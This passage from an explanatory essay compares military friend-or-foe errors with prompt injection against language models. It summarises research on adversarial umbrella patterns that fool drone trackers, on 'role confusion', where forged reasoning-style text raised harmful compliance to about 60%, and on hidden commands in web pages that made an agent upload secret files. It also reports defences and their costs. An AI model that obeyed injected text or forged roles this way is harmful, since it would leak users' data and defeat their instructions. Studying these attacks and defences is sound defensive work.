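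The timing may also have contributed. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and according to The Daily Beast, the Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when the jets appeared on radar, flying toward them. A defender who has just been attacked has good reason to expect more foes and to tighten the threshold for accepting an aircraft as friendly, but this puts friends who arrive at that moment in more danger than usual.

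Earlier cases had several causes. In 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to New Lines Magazine's summary of the findings, the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it, and the battery's crew lacked both training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the error. Another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot the same year. In December 2024 an American ship mistook a US Navy Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down, though both crew members survived.

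None of these cases shows a foe passing as a friend, as German bombers did in 1940, but this does not show that mimics are rare. Friendly fire leaves the victim's own side with wreckage, often a surviving crew, and a strong reason to investigate. After a successful mimic attack, the defender may record only that nobody detected the attacker, and the attacker has a reason to keep the trick secret so that it can be used again.

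### Printed patterns that mislead a camera

Experiments can provide error rates that are not available from wars. In the most relevant recent experiment, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a printed umbrella to mislead drones that follow a person.

Such a drone starts from a picture of its target. In each new video frame, a neural network draws a box around whatever best matches that picture, and the drone flies forward or backward to keep the box the same size. The pattern on the umbrella makes the network draw the box around only a small part of the pattern. The software responds as if the person had moved away, so the drone comes closer. If the box shrinks to half the proper height, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the box's size, so a drone that started 12 metres away would stop at 6.

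A more elaborate pattern contains smaller and smaller versions of the lure. As the drone approaches and its camera picks up more detail, the box shrinks again and the drone keeps moving closer. Xie and colleagues designed these patterns with full knowledge of the tracking network. In their physical tests, the elaborate patterns brought the drone to within half a metre every time, while the simpler ones never did.

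Those perfect scores came from limited tests. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand and walked forward until the box regained its original size. The person and the place were the same as in the videos used to design the patterns. The tests started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, so some began within the 9 metres that counted as close enough to capture the drone with a net gun.

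The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they didn't know, ten times each. Only one of the researchers' umbrellas worked. It had a simple pattern that happened to look like a standing person.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 6 of 10 |
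| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 8 of 10 |

This is good evidence that a printed object can mislead a finished product outdoors, but weak evidence of how often, since 6 successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The elaborate patterns had done best against known networks but did worst on networks they weren't designed for.

The study also tested defences against adapted attacks. PercepGuard, which checks whether a tracked box moves like the kind of object it is supposed to contain, raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the original patterns but in only 2.8% against patterns redesigned to evade it. Another defence, VOGUES, still flagged 52.4% of the redesigned patterns, but it also flagged an ordinary umbrella 66.3% of the time, so its alarm would be of little use when people are carrying umbrellas.

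These conditions differ greatly from those a Russian truck faces. Xie and colleagues worked mostly within 20 metres, and their tests on phone video suggest a possible range of 30 or 40 metres. A drone searching a road presumably has to pick out vehicles from much farther away. The umbrella also acts on a tracker that has already locked on to its target, whereas the stripes are supposed to prevent the software from flagging the truck at all. Whoever painted the trucks may never have seen the Hornet's software. However, Russia could recover crashed drones and study them, as Xie and colleagues suggest an attacker would do with a commercial model.

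Counting destroyed trucks wouldn't show whether the stripes work, even if both armies published their figures. Units on the most dangerous roads have the most reason to paint their vehicles, so striped trucks could suffer heavier losses than plain ones even if the paint helped. A fair test would involve flying the drone over similar trucks with and without stripes, on varied roads and in varied light, and recording the software's flags separately from the operator's decisions. If, hypothetically, the software flagged 80% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones, testers would need about 80 independent passes over each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine could run such a test with captured trucks and may well have done so, but it would have good reason to keep the result secret.

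## Language models that judge who is speaking by style

A drone over a supply road can identify a truck only by its appearance. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, also has source labels, which the surrounding software attaches to each piece of text. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that some models still rely more on a text's style than on its label, and outsiders can copy that style.

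### One stream of text

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The sequence contains the operator's instructions, the user's requests, the model's earlier replies and the reasoning that many models write before replying. If the model runs as an agent, the sequence also contains what its tools return, such as a web page or an email.

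Labels inside the sequence mark the source of each part, and each source has a different degree of authority. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI ranks its own system instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and finally text from tools. The model may use text from a web page as information, but it shouldn't follow instructions in it.

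Prompt injection is an attack in which text from a source with little authority gains the authority of a more trusted source. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the page contains a hidden command to upload a file of passwords, and the agent obeys. A hidden command that passes for the user's is a mimic, and obeying it is a false acceptance. Products already in use have had this weakness. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email could make an assistant send confidential files without the user clicking on anything.

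Outsiders can't normally type the real labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in a write-up of their paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the provider's software adds the labels and neutralises imitations, for instance by splitting them into ordinary characters. The labels therefore work like authentication, but they protect the user only if the model acts on them.

### Reading the label's trace inside the model

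Ye and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state follows the label or the style. The two always agree in ordinary conversations, so a detector trained on conversations could learn either one, and the researchers had to separate them.

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text that didn't belong to any role in a conversation.
2. They made five copies of each, labelled as system instructions, user text, the model's reasoning, the model's reply and tool output.
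3. They ran the model on every copy and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.
4. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to work out from a token's activations which label the token was under.

For activations h, the probe computes one weighted sum per role and turns the sums into probabilities:

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_s · h + b_s), summed over all roles s

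The copies contain identical text, so the probe can learn only the label's effect. The average probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning role across a passage can serve as the passage's "reasoning score", and the average for the user role can serve as its "user score".

The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning and 3% for the user's text. The model's reasoning still scored 83% when they removed all the labels. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, it scored 85%, and the reasoning's user score was 2%.

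They repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models, this time labelling users' words as tool output. The label then conflicts with the style, as it does when a web page contains a command that sounds like the user's.

| Model | User score, correct label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
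| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style affected the scores far more than the label did. The false label lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points. If the label determined the scores, the third column would be near 0% and the last near 100%. Ye and colleagues call this reliance on style "role confusion", meaning that untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

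### From confusion to successful attacks

To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, the researchers added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models from 2025. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard attacks. With the forged reasoning, they complied with about 60% on average, ranging from 17% for the most resistant version of GPT-5 to more than 80% for three of the other models.

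Another language model then rewrote each forgery to make the same argument without sounding like the target model's reasoning. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning score of the forged passages fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original forgeries. Across all 626 attacks, with and without the imitated style, 9% succeeded in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

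This is good evidence that style matters, because the argument stayed the same. But the rewriting may also have changed properties of the text other than style.

In the agent experiment, gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page in which the researchers had hidden a command to upload a file of secrets. Across 1,000 trials, they kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different surroundings, many of which stated a source for it. They measured the user score of the command alone. The agent obeyed in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group. The score still predicted whether the agent would obey after the researchers accounted for the stated source.

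These trials don't fully establish that confusion causes obedience. The researchers controlled the surroundings, not the score itself, so the surroundings could have influenced the agent in some other way. The 70% also shouldn't be used as an estimate for agents in general. In a separate agent test, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% against the other models.

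The score is available before the model replies, so a defender could raise an alarm whenever the score and the label disagree. Ye and colleagues suggest this as a topic for research.

### How far the result reaches

The probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same test on closed models because they can't see the activations. The forged reasoning also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time against models from three other developers.

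The linear probe shows that label and style push the activations in a shared direction, but not that the model has lost the label information. The model might also store the label in another form that this probe doesn't detect and that further training could teach it to use.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting system and user instructions and used three methods to predict from its activations which one it would follow. Each method's best accuracy was between 81% and 97%, but the methods relied on largely different directions in the activations. The researchers then pushed the activations along various directions to make the model follow the system instruction more often. Pushing along an average of four probes raised the rate from 13% to 53%, while pushing along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. An accurate probe may therefore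 detect something that has little influence on what the model does.

No direct replication of the role probes seems to have appeared, and this work is the closest follow-up. Its main experiment used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, mostly about format and wording. For each of eight models, the researchers compared how often the model followed the system's instruction when it had its own label and when both instructions were in the user's message. The label raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b. It made almost no difference for two models and lowered the rate for three others.

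Labels therefore do affect some models, including one that Ye and colleagues probed. The evidence is consistent with labels having some influence but a good imitation often overriding them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, went beyond this evidence in taking their paper as confirmation that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input.

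In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. Their impression, which they have not measured, is that these models have learned to discount text that sounds like their own reasoning. That would have a serious drawback, because a model that discounts its genuine reasoning is rejecting a friendly signal. They also cite a May 2026 study in which automated prompt injections still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4. Both models now have successors.

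### Training on attacks

The most direct defence is to train the model on examples of prompt injection. Many published defences have failed adaptive tests, so the results of such tests are the ones to look for.

Guo's team at OpenAI ran such a test on GPT-5-Mini. During training, a second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini violate a higher-ranking instruction, tested them, and revised them based on the results. A short program checked each reply and rewarded GPT-5-Mini when it followed the higher-ranking instruction. The team then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained versions, with bounties for success.

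| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor checking replies | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The attackers worked on the same types of task used in training, so the table doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar tasks. The model went from resisting 44% of a fixed set of injections through tools to resisting 100%, but those attacks couldn't adapt. When the researchers trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

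The loss in usefulness was small. The share of ordinary chat answers that judges preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics questions did not fall. Keeping the loss small depended on training examples that only looked forbidden, for which refusing counted as a failure. Without them, average helpfulness on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

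These results can't show whether the model learned to respect labels or to recognise attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mainly learn to recognise attacks, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks unlike those in their training.

A developer can instead train a separate classifier to detect injected text. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared several such detectors on four collections of attacks. PromptGuard missed 28% to 54% of the injections, while DataSentinel missed at most 2.3%. The comparison doesn't report how much harmless text each detector blocked.

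### Marks that outsiders cannot produce

Another approach is to strengthen the mark that separates trusted from untrusted text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that no model can prevent every injection if it represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation. The claim gives no estimate of how often attacks would succeed, and it doesn't cover designs that do enforce a separation.

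*ASIDE* (2025) is one such design. The application declares which text is data, as an email service might with incoming messages, and the model rotates the numbers that represent each data token by 90 degrees. An attacker who controls only the words of an email can't undo the rotation. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 71.4% on a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. That is clearly higher than the scores with smaller rotations, but well short of full separation.

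Zhang and colleagues go further and restrict how the model uses untrusted text. Their application gives every token one of four source labels. The model then adjusts its attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones:

attention score = (ordinary score from content) + B(source of this token, source of the earlier token)

B is close to zero for most pairs of sources. It is strongly negative when the user's text or the model's own reply would draw on untrusted text, so the untrusted text has almost no influence. B depends only on the labels, which an attacker can't change, whatever words they choose.

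On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of injections from 17–33% to below 1% on all four collections. Two attacks that the researchers designed with full knowledge of the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% without the defence. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the defended model's answers to the original's in 43% to 61% of cases, depending on which of four small models the researchers used. 50% would mean the two were equally good.

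The real loss of usefulness is probably much larger, because those ordinary requests didn't test whether the model could still use an untrusted document. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content under the untrusted label as thoroughly as it does attacks. In their training examples, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. In a real application, nothing marks which sentence an attacker planted. If the application labels the whole web page untrusted, the agent can barely read the page it is supposed to summarise.

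Such methods are also unavailable to many developers. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that separate channels for instructions and data may require a different interface and a retrained model, which is difficult for developers who rent a closed model.

### When the model ignores a genuine label

Zhang and colleagues also showed why an unforgeable label isn't enough. They kept every source label in their trained models but set B to zero. The models still received the correct source of each token, but the labels no longer restricted their attention. Injections then succeeded in 8% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on three of the collections.

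| Injections that succeeded | Tasks like those in training | Classification tasks | Mathematics tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Unpredictable markers around untrusted text | 15.8% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| Source labels that restrict attention | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| The same labels, with the restriction switched off | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

The result in the last row is worse than having no defence. The model had learned its task while the restriction was blocking untrusted text, so it presumably never had to learn another way to ignore that text. The second row comes from a simpler defence that puts random markers, which outsiders can't guess, around untrusted text. On the tutoring tasks, attacks succeeded more often with the markers than without them.

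In an example with invented numbers, a model obeys any command whose total score is above zero. Sounding like the user adds 4 points, a user label adds 1 and a tool label subtracts 1. A command from a web page that has a tool label but sounds like the user scores 3, so the model obeys it even though the label is genuine and correct. If the tool label subtracted 5 points instead, the command would score −1 and the model would not obey it.

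A genuine label makes perfect recognition possible, but a model that gives it too little weight can do far worse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly warns that labels must have a real effect.

### Limiting what an agent may do

The remaining approach assumes that some injections will succeed. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injections in job applications, describes system designs that restrict what untrusted text may influence, to limit the harm from an injection. For example, the software around an agent could block uploads once the agent has read a web page. An agent that only has to summarise a page doesn't need to upload anything. That restriction would stop the theft in Ye and colleagues' experiment, however strongly the model identified the command as the user's.

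The restriction interferes with tasks that need both steps. Suppose 150 of an agent's 1,000 daily tasks involve reading a web page and then sending something to someone. The software must refuse those 150 tasks or ask the user to approve each one, and a user who sees 150 requests a day may stop reading them.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) measures how much usefulness an agent loses under a related restriction, which limits what reaches the agent rather than what it may do. Extra steps extract the data the task needs from a tool's output and remove anything that might trigger an unwanted action. Without an attack, these steps reduced the agent's usefulness by 28% with gpt-oss-120b and by 45% with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, because they introduced mistakes. The agent was more useful under attack than without one, but this was partly because its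 usefulness without an attack was so low.

Restrictions on actions also can't protect the work that the agent is allowed to do. A web page that can't make an agent upload a file may still cause it to write a misleading summary. And the restrictions apply only to sources that the application marks as untrusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that an attacker who compromises a trusted source can get around them. If an application treats all internal email as trusted, a message from a colleague's hijacked account arrives with a genuine label, much like a reply from a captured transponder.
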